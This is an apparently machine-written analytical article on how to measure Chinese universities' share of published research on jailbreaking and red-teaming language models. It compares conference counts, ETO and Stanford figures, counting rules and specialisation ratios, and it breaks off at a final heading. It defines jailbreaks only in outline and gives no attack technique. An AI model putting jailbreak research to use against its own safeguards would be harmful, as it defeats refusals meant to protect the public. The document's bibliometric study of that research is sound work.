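# The share of Chinese universities in research on jailbreaking language models

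## What is counted and what a share means

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse. Red-teaming means probing a model to find and fix harmful behaviour, and jailbreaks are among the things a red team tries. The survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes red-teaming as a controlled process that the model's developer typically runs, and distinguishes it from malicious attack. Academics, many of them at universities in mainland China, also study jailbreaks and red-teaming and publish their findings.

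Chinese universities' share of jailbreak papers is hard to measure because it depends on which venues one searches, which papers count as being on the topic, and what makes a paper Chinese. In published figures for two wider fields, China ranks first in the world in research on attacking machine-learning systems and second in research on AI safety. Jailbreak papers belong to both fields.

### The conferences

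In computer science, conference papers fill much of the role that journal articles have in other disciplines. Researchers submit a full-length paper, reviewers accept or reject it, and the conference publishes the accepted papers as its proceedings. Singh and Gupta's (2026) statistical study of publications, *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, limits its search to journal articles and conference papers as the dominant formats in computer science and AI, without ranking one above the other. For work on language models, though, the model being tested can be superseded before a slow journal review ends, and most groups try a conference first.

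Ten conferences make up the base:

- **Machine learning:** NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).
- **Language processing:** ACL (the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics), NAACL (the meeting of its North American chapter) and EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing).
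- **Security:** the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, CCS (the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security) and NDSS (the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium).

Starting the count in 2023 leaves out few papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, classified all 55,794 papers that the three machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 onwards, excluding NeurIPS 2026. It found 2,328 safety papers, of which 2,214 date from 2023 or later. The choice of end date matters far more. Only 471 of the 2,214 appeared in 2023 and 2024, so a count that stops at the end of 2024, as the published country figures do, covers about a fifth of the safety papers since 2023. Jailbreak papers may not have grown at quite the same rate, but they are a large enough part of safety research that such a count probably misses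 most of them too.

### The share and its denominator

The share is a simple fraction:

share = (matching papers with at least one author at a mainland Chinese university) ÷ (all matching papers)

A mainland Chinese university is a degree-granting institution in China outside Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, though a few institutions are hard to place.

Suppose the ten conferences published 200 matching papers and 70 of them had a mainland university author. The share is 35%. If 50 of the 200 came from companies alone, a count limited to academic research would exclude them, and the share would rise to 47% (70 of 150). Dividing the 70 by all the papers that mainland universities published at these conferences, say 7,000, gives 1%. That figure is also correct, but it measures how much of those universities' research is about jailbreaking rather than their share of jailbreaking research.

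Missing data can change the denominator unintentionally. Suppose 70 of 200 papers are Chinese, or 35%, but a database has no affiliation for 20 of the 200, including seven of the Chinese papers. The remaining 63 Chinese papers are 31.5% of all 200 papers, but 35% of the 180 with known affiliations.

Missing affiliations may distort the best-known country figures, which come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In ETO's *AI safety* table, the shares of the ten leading countries add up to only 57%, even though an article with authors in two countries counts for both. Other countries must account for some of the remainder. But ETO also warns that some articles lack information about where their authors work, and its wording suggests that these articles are still counted in the total. If so, every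 country's share is somewhat too low. A count from conference papers largely avoids this problem because the affiliations are on the first page.

### What makes a paper Chinese

ETO credits a country with an article if at least one author belongs to an organisation there. Under this method, called whole counting, an article counts once, in full, for every country or institution on its byline.

Whole counting gives China full credit for a paper even when most of its authors list no mainland institution. For example, the survey by Lin and colleagues has twelve authors. One lists Tsinghua University and the company LibrAI, and two list Harbin Institute of Technology. The other nine list no mainland institution; their affiliations are LibrAI, two Australian universities and a university in Abu Dhabi. The survey still counts as one full paper for China, as a paper written entirely in Beijing would,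 and also as one full paper for Australia. Shares under whole counting can therefore add up to more than 100%, so if China has 30%, the other countries' shares can total more than 70%. First-author, last-author and fractional counting each divide the credit differently.

ETO's numerator also includes papers from organizations other than universities. An "organization in the specified country" can be a company, and Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu all appear in ETO's tables of leading firms. A Tencent paper with no university co-author therefore raises China's share in ETO's figures, though it would be left out of a count of university papers.

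### Which papers match

The narrowest workable definition, the title rule, counts a paper if it studies language models and its title contains "jailbreak" or "red team" in any form. Anyone with a conference's list of accepted papers can apply it and get nearly the same answer. The rule specifies language models because security conferences may also include papers on jailbreaking phones or red-teaming ordinary computer networks. Surveys and papers on preventing jailbreaks often have "jailbreak" in their titles too, so the result is a count of research about jailbreaking, not of new attacks.

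The title rule misses work that uses other terms. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, describes a test set called SALAD-Bench from Shanghai AI Laboratory and a framework called ToolSword from Fudan University. Both concern unsafe behaviour in language models, but neither name contains either of the rule's two words. Omissions like these change the share only if they are more common in one country than another. If Chinese groups prefer "safety benchmark" where American groups write "red-teaming", the rule understates the Chinese share. No one seems to have published a measurement of this.

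Searching abstracts as well as titles recovers some of the missing papers but lets in others that mention jailbreaks only as motivation for other work. Singh and Gupta, for example, searched two large citation databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for records that mentioned language models, either security or vulnerability, and at least one term from a list that included "jailbreak", "prompt injection" and "membership inference". Removing duplicates left 410 publications. They acknowledge that the method can admit papers whose main subject is something else and can miss papers that use different vocabulary. Their query omits "red team" but includes membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, a privacy problem unrelated to refusals.

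A wider definition includes defences and evaluations whatever words they use, so a person or a model has to judge each paper. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to read every title and abstract and assign each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains. It assigned 286 papers to red-teaming, 298 to adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands hostile inputs), and 199 to safeguards. A jailbreak paper could reasonably be assigned to any of these three. Counting red-teaming alone gives a denominator of 286, and counting all three gives 783, from the same conferences and the same classifier. The smaller figure probably leaves out some jailbreak papers, but the larger one is too high, because adversarial robustness was already the biggest safety topic in 2020, before chatbots made jailbreaking a research subject.

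The widest definition covers all attacks on machine learning. Lin and colleagues distinguish adversarial attacks, which mainly aim to make a model err, for example by misclassifying an input, from jailbreaks, which aim to produce output that breaks safety guidelines. The table in ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* uses the widest definition. Its counts and percentages imply a total of roughly 33,000 articles for 2019 to 2024, compared with a few hundred red-teaming papers at the machine-learning conferences. China's share of those 33,000 articles therefore mostly reflects research on other kinds of attack.

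ETO's AI safety category is also broad. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, it covers research on making AI systems work as intended with minimal side effects, including work on explainability, bias and robustness to hostile inputs. ETO identifies these papers with a classifier trained on staff judgements and asks readers to treat the results as estimates. Jailbreak papers should qualify as robustness research, so the same paper can be in both of ETO's categories, and a country can rank differently in each even though its jailbreak research is the same.

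### "Safety" and "security" in Chinese

According to Concordia AI, the Chinese term 人工智能安全 (*réngōng zhìnéng ānquán*) covers both "AI safety", preventing broad harm from accidents and misuse, and "AI security", protecting AI systems from attack. In its report, Concordia AI translates the term as "AI safety/security" when the context does not make clear which is meant.

For most topics, a careful reader can tell whether 安全 means safety or security; guarding a data centre, for example, is security. Jailbreaking is harder to place because the person attacks the model but the harm falls on the public, and Concordia AI lists robustness to adversarial attack among the subjects that belong to both. A Chinese list of 人工智能安全 research may therefore include jailbreak papers along with data protection work, which an English list of "AI safety" papers would leave out. The English list may also omit a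 jailbreak paper presented as security research. A comparison of the two lists would reflect differences in vocabulary as well as in research. The title rule mostly avoids this problem, since "jailbreak" is narrower than either term and the ten conferences publish in English. Papers that appear only in Chinese are not counted in the base. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* notes that ETO's figures also exclude them and that this could affect the numbers for Chinese authors.

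### Why preprints make a poor base

Most of these papers also circulate as preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review, usually on the repository arXiv. Counting preprints would be quicker and would include work that never reaches a conference, which was most of the work in the field's early days. In *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), an early review, only 3 of the 15 sources on the vulnerabilities of language models had passed peer review. A conference count for 2023 therefore misses much of what researchers wrote that year.

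The case against counting preprints had become much stronger by 2026. Monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of new limits (Boboris, 2026). Submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (闻乐, 2026). Gault (2026), at the news site 404 Media, quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and "salami" papers, where researchers slice one study into several articles. A preprint count credits a group three times if it slices one jailbreak study into three papers. By contrast, reviewers at the three machine-learning conferences reject 70 to 80% of submissions.

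Since 1 October 2026 arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month, including rejected papers. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so large collaborations can take turns, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. It will probably affect a laboratory where one member submits everything much more than one where students submit their own papers. Preprint counts from before and after that date are therefore not strictly comparable, and the distortion depends on who submits each laboratory's papers, which nobody records by country. The cap has not reduced total submissions so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 in October.

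The cap was the latest of several changes at arXiv. Gault reports that within about a year it had stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science, begun requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and introduced one-year bans for submitting AI-generated slop. Any of these changes could affect who appears in a preprint count.

### The nearest published counts

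There appears to be no published count, by country or university, of jailbreak and red-teaming papers at the ten conferences since 2023. Searches in English and Chinese found only related studies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* is the closest in topic and venue, but it covers only the machine-learning conferences, and its analysis of who publishes tracks a chosen list of safety organisations and funders. It confirms a link to one of these for about 600 of its roughly 2,300 safety papers and gives no affiliation for the rest. Singh and Gupta study the vulnerability literature, but their research questions cover growth, venues, citations and themes, not countries. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranks countries, with the United States and China consistently in the top two places from 2019 to 2024, but it counts language-model papers of every kind.

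## Two published answers: China first in attack research, second in safety research

The country figures for these two fields cover 2019 to 2024 and come from ETO's *Research Almanac*, an online dashboard of research statistics that ETO last updated on 11 August 2026. In adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them, ETO counts about three Chinese articles for every two American ones. In AI safety, it counts about seven American articles for every four Chinese ones.

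| | Attack research: China | Attack research: US | AI safety: China | AI safety: US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 8,984 | 6,064 | 6,772 | 11,829 |
| Share of all articles | 27% | 18% | 12% | 21% |
| Growth, 2019–2024 | 105% | −9% | 365% | 66% |
| Citations per article | 25.9 | 43.3 | 35.5 | 48.1 |
| Highly cited articles | 1,084 | 854 | 916 | 1,643 |
| Share of highly cited articles | 32% | 26% | 16% | 30% |

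"Highly cited" means the 10% of articles in each year with the most citations.

### The case for each answer

A jailbreak is an attack, so the count of attack articles seems the natural guide. Singh and Gupta found that early work on the security of language models largely extended adversarial machine learning and language processing. Groups that already knew how to attack image classifiers could apply that experience to chatbots, and China had more papers from such groups than any other country. China also leads among highly cited articles, so its first place does not depend on papers that other researchers ignore. Its lead has grown as well. If output changed steadily in both China and the United States, each published roughly 1,000 attack articles in 2019, and by 2024 China was publishing about 2,000, twice the American number.

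One argument for using the safety count is that a jailbreak defeats the training that teaches a model to refuse, so a jailbreak paper tests a safety measure and belongs with other research on whether safety measures work. The American lead in safety research is larger than China's lead in attack research, and it is just as large among highly cited articles. ETO also built a classifier specifically for AI safety and measured its accuracy, which it does not appear to have done for adversarial machine learning.

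The US lead in safety research was shrinking fast, however. If growth was steady, as assumed above, the United States published more than three times as many safety articles as China in 2019 but only 1.2 to 1.3 times as many in 2024. Most jailbreak papers date from 2023 or later, so the last years of each series matter most here. By then, China's position in both fields was probably stronger than its six-year share suggests.

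### How ETO makes the counts

ETO starts from the Merged Academic Corpus. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus, it holds more than 280 million scholarly articles from The Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, arXiv and Papers with Code. These include preprints and working papers as well as peer-reviewed work, and a paper in an obscure journal counts as much as one at NeurIPS.

The same paper often appears in several of these sources. Software merges two records if, for example, their titles match and either their abstracts or their authors' surnames match too. It dates the merged record by the earliest version. A jailbreak paper posted in November 2023 and presented at a conference in 2024 should therefore count once, for 2023. If its authors rewrote the title, abstract and reference list in between, the software may miss the match and count the paper twice.

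ETO then keeps only articles with an English title or abstract. An article written in Chinese can qualify through an English abstract, but the corpus has relatively few such articles because Chinese policies have made the country's publication data hard for ETO to obtain. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac advises particular care with figures on China for this reason. The missing articles are a serious problem for measuring China's total research output, but they matter little for a comparison with the ten conferences.

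The next step is to decide which articles are on the topic. To build the safety classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as AI safety or not. Other researchers, working from the same definition, independently labelled 256 of the articles and agreed with the staff 75% of the time. The staff then wrote 83 rules, most of them based on keywords, text patterns or dates. Software used the rules to provisionally label the articles, including another 15,000 that nobody had read, and trained a model on the labelled articles.

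When ETO checked the model against human labels, 73.1% of the articles it flagged were safety research (its precision), and it flagged 79.8% of the safety articles (its recall). For every 100 safety articles, the model therefore finds about 80 and wrongly adds about 29 others. These errors roughly cancel in the worldwide total, but they may not cancel for each country, and ETO gives no accuracy figures by country. It is also unclear how well the model recognises jailbreak papers. ETO had published its definition of AI safety by June 2023, when there were few such papers to train the model on, and it does not mention retraining it since.

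ETO does not name the method behind the attack count. Adversarial machine learning is not on its list of subjects with their own classifier, so ETO probably uses its general method for tagging research fields, which *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) describes. For each field, software converts the text of a Wikipedia page and the sources it cites into a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It does the same for every article's title and abstract, then measures how close each article is to each field. The fields form a hierarchy, from computer science at the top down to topics as narrow as differential privacy. An article gets the three closest fields at each level, but it can get a narrow field only if the broader field above it is also among its closest.

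This method ranks fields against each other and sets no minimum similarity, so an article can end up under adversarial machine learning because the other available topics fit it even less well. Aiken and colleagues checked that related fields, such as business and economics, came out as similar. That is reassuring about the method in general but gives no error rate for any one topic. The attack count could be considerably too high or too low, and no one outside ETO could tell.

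The last step is to assign a country. Software matches each author's printed affiliation to an organisation, and usually takes the country from a public registry of research organisations. ETO has no country for 28% of the distinct organisations in its corpus. These may be mostly small organisations with few papers, but their articles still count towards the worldwide total, so missing country data lowers every country's share.

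Missing affiliations may also lower the safety shares more than the attack shares. The ten leading countries' shares add up to 77% in attack research and 57% in safety research. Part of that difference could be real, if safety research is spread over more countries. But it is unwise to conclude from China's 27% in attack research and 12% in safety research that it is more than twice as prominent in attack research. Comparing China with the United States within each field is safer, because both shares have the same denominator, and missing affiliations distort the comparison only if they are more common in one of the two countries.

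ETO's figure for China may also include papers from Hong Kong, which a count of mainland universities would leave out. ETO uses "country" for any place with its own international country code, and warns that territories may or may not appear separately from the state they belong to.

### Why the two answers differ

The two counts use the same corpus, years and rule for crediting countries. They differ in topic, and perhaps in the method of tagging it.

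ETO's earlier analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, gives an idea of how broad the safety category is. The prominent clusters of papers in it were about data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. Only data poisoning is a kind of attack, so a country could lead this field by a wide margin because of its fairness research and publish very little on jailbreaks.

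The attack count still seems to consist mostly of work on systems older than chatbots, such as image classifiers. American attack research shrank by 9% between 2019 and 2024, the years in which jailbreaking became a research subject. If jailbreak papers were a large part of the total, American attack research should have grown.

In a third topic, research that combines AI with cybersecurity, ETO counts 10,367 Chinese articles (19%) and 9,444 American ones (17%) over the same period. China has about 1.5 articles for each American one in attack research, 1.1 in AI and cybersecurity, and 0.6 in safety. Jailbreak research could plausibly fall anywhere in that range. Singh and Gupta mapped which keywords occur together in papers on language-model security and found that "jailbreak", "adversarial attack" and "AI safety" were all closely tied to "large language model".

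Jailbreak papers are also too few to noticeably affect either total. Suppose that 1,000 of the roughly 33,000 attack articles concern jailbreaks, which is probably an overestimate for a period ending in 2024. If all of them had a Chinese author, China's share of the remaining articles would be about 25%. If none did, it would be about 28%. Both figures are plausible, so the published 27% is compatible with almost any Chinese share of jailbreak papers. The same is true of the 12% in safety research. The two counts do show that China and the United States are by far the largest producers in both of the fields that jailbreak research belongs to.

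### What citations add

American articles have more citations on average than Chinese ones in both fields: 43.3 against 25.9 in attack research, and 48.1 against 35.5 in safety research. Multiplying these averages by the number of articles gives total citations, and by that measure the United States overtakes China in attack research, with about 263,000 against 233,000. In safety research, the American lead is wider by citations than by number of articles, at about 569,000 against 240,000.

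These averages put China at a disadvantage, though, because its output grew much faster, so its articles are newer on average and have had less time to collect citations. ETO's highly cited category avoids this problem by comparing each article only with others from the same year. By that measure, the two countries are almost equal in safety research, where 13.5% of Chinese articles and 13.9% of American ones are highly cited. In attack research, the figures are 12.1% and 14.1%. All four are above the worldwide share of 10%.

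Most of the remaining gap comes from a small number of heavily cited American articles. Highly cited American attack articles average 226 citations, against 129 for Chinese ones. Based on the table, the other American attack articles average about 13 and the other Chinese ones about 12. The pattern is similar in safety research, where American articles average 235 citations against 172 in the highly cited group, and about 18 against 14 in the rest. A typical Chinese paper is therefore cited nearly as often as a typical American one, but the most cited papers are more often American. Papers with authors in both countries blur this comparison because ETO credits them in full to each country.

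Weighting by citations would be riskier still for jailbreak papers alone. The 410 publications in Singh and Gupta's collection average only about four citations each, while the top four have 313, 187, 113 and 87, together roughly 42% of the total. Any citation-weighted country share would therefore depend mainly on which countries a handful of early papers came from.

### The earlier safety figures

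ETO has published the safety count three times, with a window that moves forward a year each time.

| Period | All safety articles | US share | China share | US share, highly cited | China share, highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

China is second in all three, with the same share of the total. The American share has almost halved, but American research probably hasn't collapsed. ETO's figures for 2018 to 2023 imply about 13,500 American articles, while the latest count has 11,829. The latest count drops 2018 and adds 2024, which should have increased the number because American output was rising. Changes in the underlying data must account for at least part of the fall.

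According to its log for August 2025, ETO adopted new versions of the underlying sources and of the software that matches affiliations to organisations. Aiken and colleagues listed Web of Science among the corpus's sources in December 2024, but ETO no longer lists it. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes the new affiliation data as more accurate. ETO has not explained the fall in the American share or connected it to any of these changes, so the three rows of the table do not form a reliable trend. They do show that revising the database can move a country's share by several percentage points, even if its researchers' publications stay the same.

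### Stanford's count at six conferences

A count of conference papers is more relevant to the question. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences. Three of them (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) are among the ten in the base. The others are AAAI, a large general AI conference, and AIES and FAccT, two smaller meetings on the ethics and social effects of AI. None of the six is a security or language-processing conference.

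In 2025 the six conferences accepted 1,521 such papers, of which 812 (53%) were Chinese and 394 (26%) were American. In 2024 the United States led, with 788 of 1,278 papers to China's 322.

A change this large in one year is hard to believe. China gained 490 papers while the total grew by only 243, and American output halved. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall. That lead may explain why China would be ahead in 2025, but not why the United States was so far ahead in 2024. A change in the rule for assigning papers to countries could produce the same pattern, and the report's appendix gives no such rule. The two years together total 1,182 American papers and 1,134 Chinese ones, which is probably a safer summary than either year alone. The United States still has the larger total for 2019 to 2025.

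Responsible AI is also much broader than jailbreaking. Stanford HAI divides it into four subtopics, and a paper can belong to more than one. Security and safety is the largest, with 641 papers in 2025, up 23% from 2024. Fairness and bias has 462, transparency and explainability 405, and privacy and data governance 248. To find the papers, Stanford HAI's team searched for keywords, had people check the most ambiguous matches, and used a language model to check the rest from their titles and abstracts. The security keywords don't include "jailbreak", but most jailbreak papers would probably match others, such as "red teaming", "attacks" or "safety".

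There is no country breakdown for the 641 security and safety papers, and the overall figures are not enough to work one out. If 812 of the 1,521 papers had a Chinese author, 709 did not. Both numbers are larger than 641, so China's share of the security and safety papers could in principle be anything from zero to 100%.

The Stanford count lists Hong Kong separately, with 98 papers in 2025, so its figure for China should be close to a mainland total. That figure may include companies as well as universities.

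### The Delhi study

Singh and Gupta's study, from the University of Delhi, is closer to the subject of jailbreaking than any of these counts, but its only geographic result is that 20 of the 410 publications it covers (4.878%) have authors in more than one country.

That rate is probably too low. If it held at the main conferences, few papers would have credit to divide, so the choice between whole and fractional counting would barely affect a country's share. But in Stanford HAI's 2025 figures, the ten leading places together have 1,811 credits for at most 1,521 papers, so there are at least 290 extra credits, or about one for every five papers. Singh and Gupta acknowledge that many fields in their records were incomplete, and a missing affiliation can make an international paper look domestic.

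Their sample also contains little from the conferences in the base. Scopus and Web of Science cover conferences unevenly, and the largest source in the sample, with 34 publications, is *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*, a book series that collects the proceedings of many smaller meetings. The annual ACL meeting supplied 24 and NeurIPS 10. No other conference in the base is among the eight leading sources they list, the last of which supplied seven. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* classified 286 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR alone as red-teaming. The search terms differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Singh and Gupta also note that they miss work that appears only in the digital library of the ACM, the computing society that runs CCS. Anyone with the records could easily rank the countries behind these 410 publications, but the ranking would mostly describe research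 published outside the ten conferences.

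## Whether the share exceeds China's share of the whole field

China's first place in one field and second place in the other may mostly reflect how much research of every kind it publishes. If Chinese universities write 40% of all the papers at a conference, they will probably write about 40% of its jailbreak papers too, even if they have no special interest in jailbreaks. On this third answer, a large Chinese share is expected, and the question is whether China's share of jailbreak papers is larger than its share of all papers.

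A country's base share is its share of all papers in a field or at a conference, whatever their topic. The specialisation ratio compares its share of one topic with that base:

specialisation ratio = share of papers on the topic ÷ base share

Dividing a country's share of jailbreak papers by its share of all papers in the field gives a ratio, which is above 1 if the country publishes more on the topic than its overall output would suggest. A country with 40% of the jailbreak papers and 50% of all papers has a ratio of 0.8, so it can be the largest producer of jailbreak research and still devote a smaller part of its research to the subject than the rest of the world does.

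### The ratio in ETO's figures

Jailbreaks are attacks on language models, so the obvious comparison is with language-model research as a whole. For 2019 to 2024, ETO counts 37,377 Chinese articles on large language models (29% of the world total) and 19,925 American ones (15%). China's share of attack research (27%) is slightly below its share of language-model research, a ratio of 0.9. Its share of safety research (12%) is less than half its share of language-model research, a ratio of 0.4. The American ratios are 1.2 for attack research and 1.4 for safety research.

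Language-model research is a poor base for comparison, however, because neither topic falls entirely within it. According to ETO's documentation, an article counts as language-model research if a classifier tags it as AI and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, then labels it relevant to the development of language models. A paper on fooling image classifiers belongs to attack research but would not meet this definition. A jailbreak paper might also be excluded as not relevant to development.

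All of ETO's safety articles belong to its wider AI category, so the two can be compared more directly. That category includes 459,932 Chinese articles (25% of the total) and 261,681 American ones (14%). About 1.5% of the Chinese articles concern safety, compared with 4.5% of the American ones and 3% worldwide.

Cybersecurity research as a whole is another possible base for comparison. ETO puts China's share of it at 18% and the United States' share at 14%. The table shows the ratios on each base. Its last row compares highly cited articles on each topic with highly cited articles on language models.

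| Base | Base share: China | Base share: US | Attack ratio: China | Attack ratio: US | Safety ratio: China | Safety ratio: US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 29% | 15% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| All AI | 25% | 14% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| AI and cybersecurity | 19% | 17% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Cybersecurity | 18% | 14% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Language models, highly cited | 24% | 22% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

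China's safety ratio is below 1 in every row, so it publishes relatively little safety research whichever base is used. Its attack ratio ranges from 0.9 to 1.5. Adversarial machine learning lies between AI and computer security, and China has a bigger presence in AI than in security, so it seems to specialise in attacks when the base is security but not when it is language models. The highly cited articles also reverse the order of the two countries. China has a smaller share of the most cited language-model articles than of language-model articles in general, but a larger share of the most cited attack articles.

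Missing affiliations also affect these ratios, but comparing China's ratio with the American one largely avoids the problem. With language-model research as the base, China's ratio is about 0.8 times the American ratio in attack research and 0.3 times in safety research.

### Six years is too long a period

Of the language model papers in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, 68% date from 2023 and 2024. Attack research grew much more slowly, so its articles are spread more evenly over the six years. The ratio therefore compares attack articles from the whole period with language model papers mostly from the end of it, when China's output was much larger relative to America's.

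If growth was steady, China published a little over twice as many articles as the United States in 2024, both on attacks and on language models. China's attack ratio for that year would be 0.9 to 1.0 times the American one, so most of the gap would have closed. The corresponding figure for safety research changes much less, from 0.3 to a little under 0.4.

Chinese output on language models grew by 691% between 2019 and 2024 and American output by 288%, but ETO puts worldwide growth at 886%. Among the ten leading countries, only India grew faster than that. Smaller countries may have grown very fast, but a likelier explanation for at least part of the difference is that recent articles more often lack an affiliation. If so, ETO's figures for countries' shares of the field are too low in the years that matter for jailbreaks. Dividing China's share of jailbreak papers, counted from printed bylines,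 by ETO's 29% would then overstate its specialisation.

ETO's base also does not represent the leading conferences. It has almost two Chinese articles on language models for every American one, whereas *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* ranks the United States first at 77 leading computer science conferences in every year from 2019 to 2024. A count of conference papers should therefore be compared with a base from the same conferences.

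### ACL: half the authors in 2025

The clearest baseline for China's share of a language-processing conference comes from *ACL 2025 Opens Amid a Deepening Shift in Global NLP Research Participation* (Joanne, 2025), a post on the peer-review forum CSPaper. China had 51.0% of the roughly 20,000 authors at ACL 2025 and 51.3% of first authors, compared with 18.6% and 14.0% for the United States. In 2024, China had 30.5% of first authors and the United States had 29.5%.

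Joanne does not state whether the 20,000 authors wrote all submissions or only the accepted papers, and the available figures don't settle it. ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025) lists more than 8,300 submissions, with 1,699 papers accepted for the main conference and 1,392 for Findings, a companion publication. If the total counts an author once for each paper, the average is either about 6.5 authors per accepted paper or 2.4 per submission, and 6.5 is much more plausible for this field. But Joanne also writes that 23% of authors "submitted" two or more papers, which suggests that the total covers all submissions and counts each person once.

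China's share of accepted papers could be several percentage points lower than its share of submissions. China had over 60% of submissions to the 2026 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. It had 541 accepted papers, about 55% of the roughly 990 implied by Leiphone's breakdown by subject. If ACL's 51% describes submissions, and Chinese papers did about as well in review there as at IJCAI, China's share of accepted papers would be in the mid-forties.

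A share of authors also differs from a share of papers. Whole counting, which includes every paper with at least one author in China, must give China a share of ACL 2025 papers at least as high as its first-author share, because it adds papers on which only a later author is in China. That share also includes companies, so the share for universities alone would be somewhat lower.

The change from 2024 to 2025 is suspiciously large. Submissions rose by 70%, so there were about 4,900 in 2024. If the first-author figures describe submissions in both years, American-led papers fell from about 1,450 to 1,170 while Chinese-led ones nearly tripled. Joanne regards the change as a sharp continuation of an existing trend. China's share probably rose, but the organisers may have counted different things each year, which could explain part of the jump.

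If the rise was even half as steep, comparing jailbreak papers from several years with a base from a single year would be misleading. Suppose ACL had 20 jailbreak papers in 2024 and 80 in 2025, and China's share of them matched its share of ACL first authors each year. China would then have about 47 of the 100 papers. Dividing that share by the 2024 base of 30.5% gives a ratio of 1.5, even though Chinese researchers showed no special interest in jailbreaks in either year.

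### ICLR: 44%, 40% or 28%

ICLR accepted 5,357 of 19,525 submissions for its 2026 meeting (ICLR, 2026). The computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy analysed more than 5,000 of the accepted papers. The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* reported that, among the 50 institutions with the most papers, mainland China had about 44% of the total, the United States about 32%, and Hong Kong 7.7%.

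The chart uses whole counting by institution, which Lopushanskyy calls unique affiliation. Tsinghua University came first with 332 papers, about 6% of the conference's papers, followed by Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang and Peking universities. Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each had roughly half as many as Tsinghua. Lopushanskyy's second ranking credits only the first author's institution. Tsinghua still leads with 174 papers, about half its total in the first ranking, and the same three universities follow, though Zhejiang moves ahead of Shanghai Jiao Tong.

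The 44% is a share of credits, not papers, and it excludes every institution below the top 50. Suppose a conference has 100 papers, the top 50 institutions receive 90 credits for them, and Chinese universities have 40 of those credits, or 44%. If every Chinese paper lists two of these universities, the 40 credits come from 20 papers, and China's share of the conference's papers is 20%. If every Chinese paper lists one, the credits come from 40 papers, and another ten papers from smaller Chinese institutions would raise the share to 50%. The published 44% fits either case. Some social media users nevertheless added Hong Kong's 7.7% to it and concluded that China had contributed to more than half of the papers at the conference.

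Lopushanskyy also divided the credit for each paper among its institutions. This gave mainland China 28.1% of the total and the United States 28.3%. China's share is 16 points lower than in the viral chart, while the US share is only about four points lower. China's share probably fell further because Chinese papers list more partner institutions and China's output is more concentrated in the large universities that make the top 50.

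In AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026), Chinese institutions account for about 40% of author affiliations on poster papers, the ordinary kind of accepted paper, and American institutions for about 30%. These figures are reversed for the 4% of papers that the conference selected for talks. AI World took the affiliations from the papers. For NeurIPS 2025, it had used authors' profiles on OpenReview, the submission site, which may list a different employer for anyone who has since changed jobs. The ICLR figures are therefore more reliable, and comparisons between the two conferences are limited.

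If Chinese universities had 35% of ICLR's jailbreak papers, the ratio of that share to China's share of the whole field would be 0.8 with a base of 44%, 0.9 with 40%, and 1.2 with 28%. A valid comparison requires a base that follows the same counting rule as the jailbreak papers, and none of these three applies whole counting to countries.

### No base for the security conferences

No one appears to have published country shares for all papers at the four security conferences. ETO's cybersecurity figures are the nearest substitute, but they are not a close match. India has 17% of the articles in ETO's figures, almost as many as China, while the four conferences are highly selective and probably have quite a different mix of countries. Until someone counts all the conferences' papers, the Chinese share of their jailbreak papers can't be reliably compared with the Chinese share of all their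 papers.

More recent data suggest that any estimate of China's share of all AI research from before 2025 is already too low. In *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, Poleg used OpenAlex, a large open index of publications, and found that China's share of AI papers in 2025 was roughly twice the American share.

### Whether official ratings move submissions

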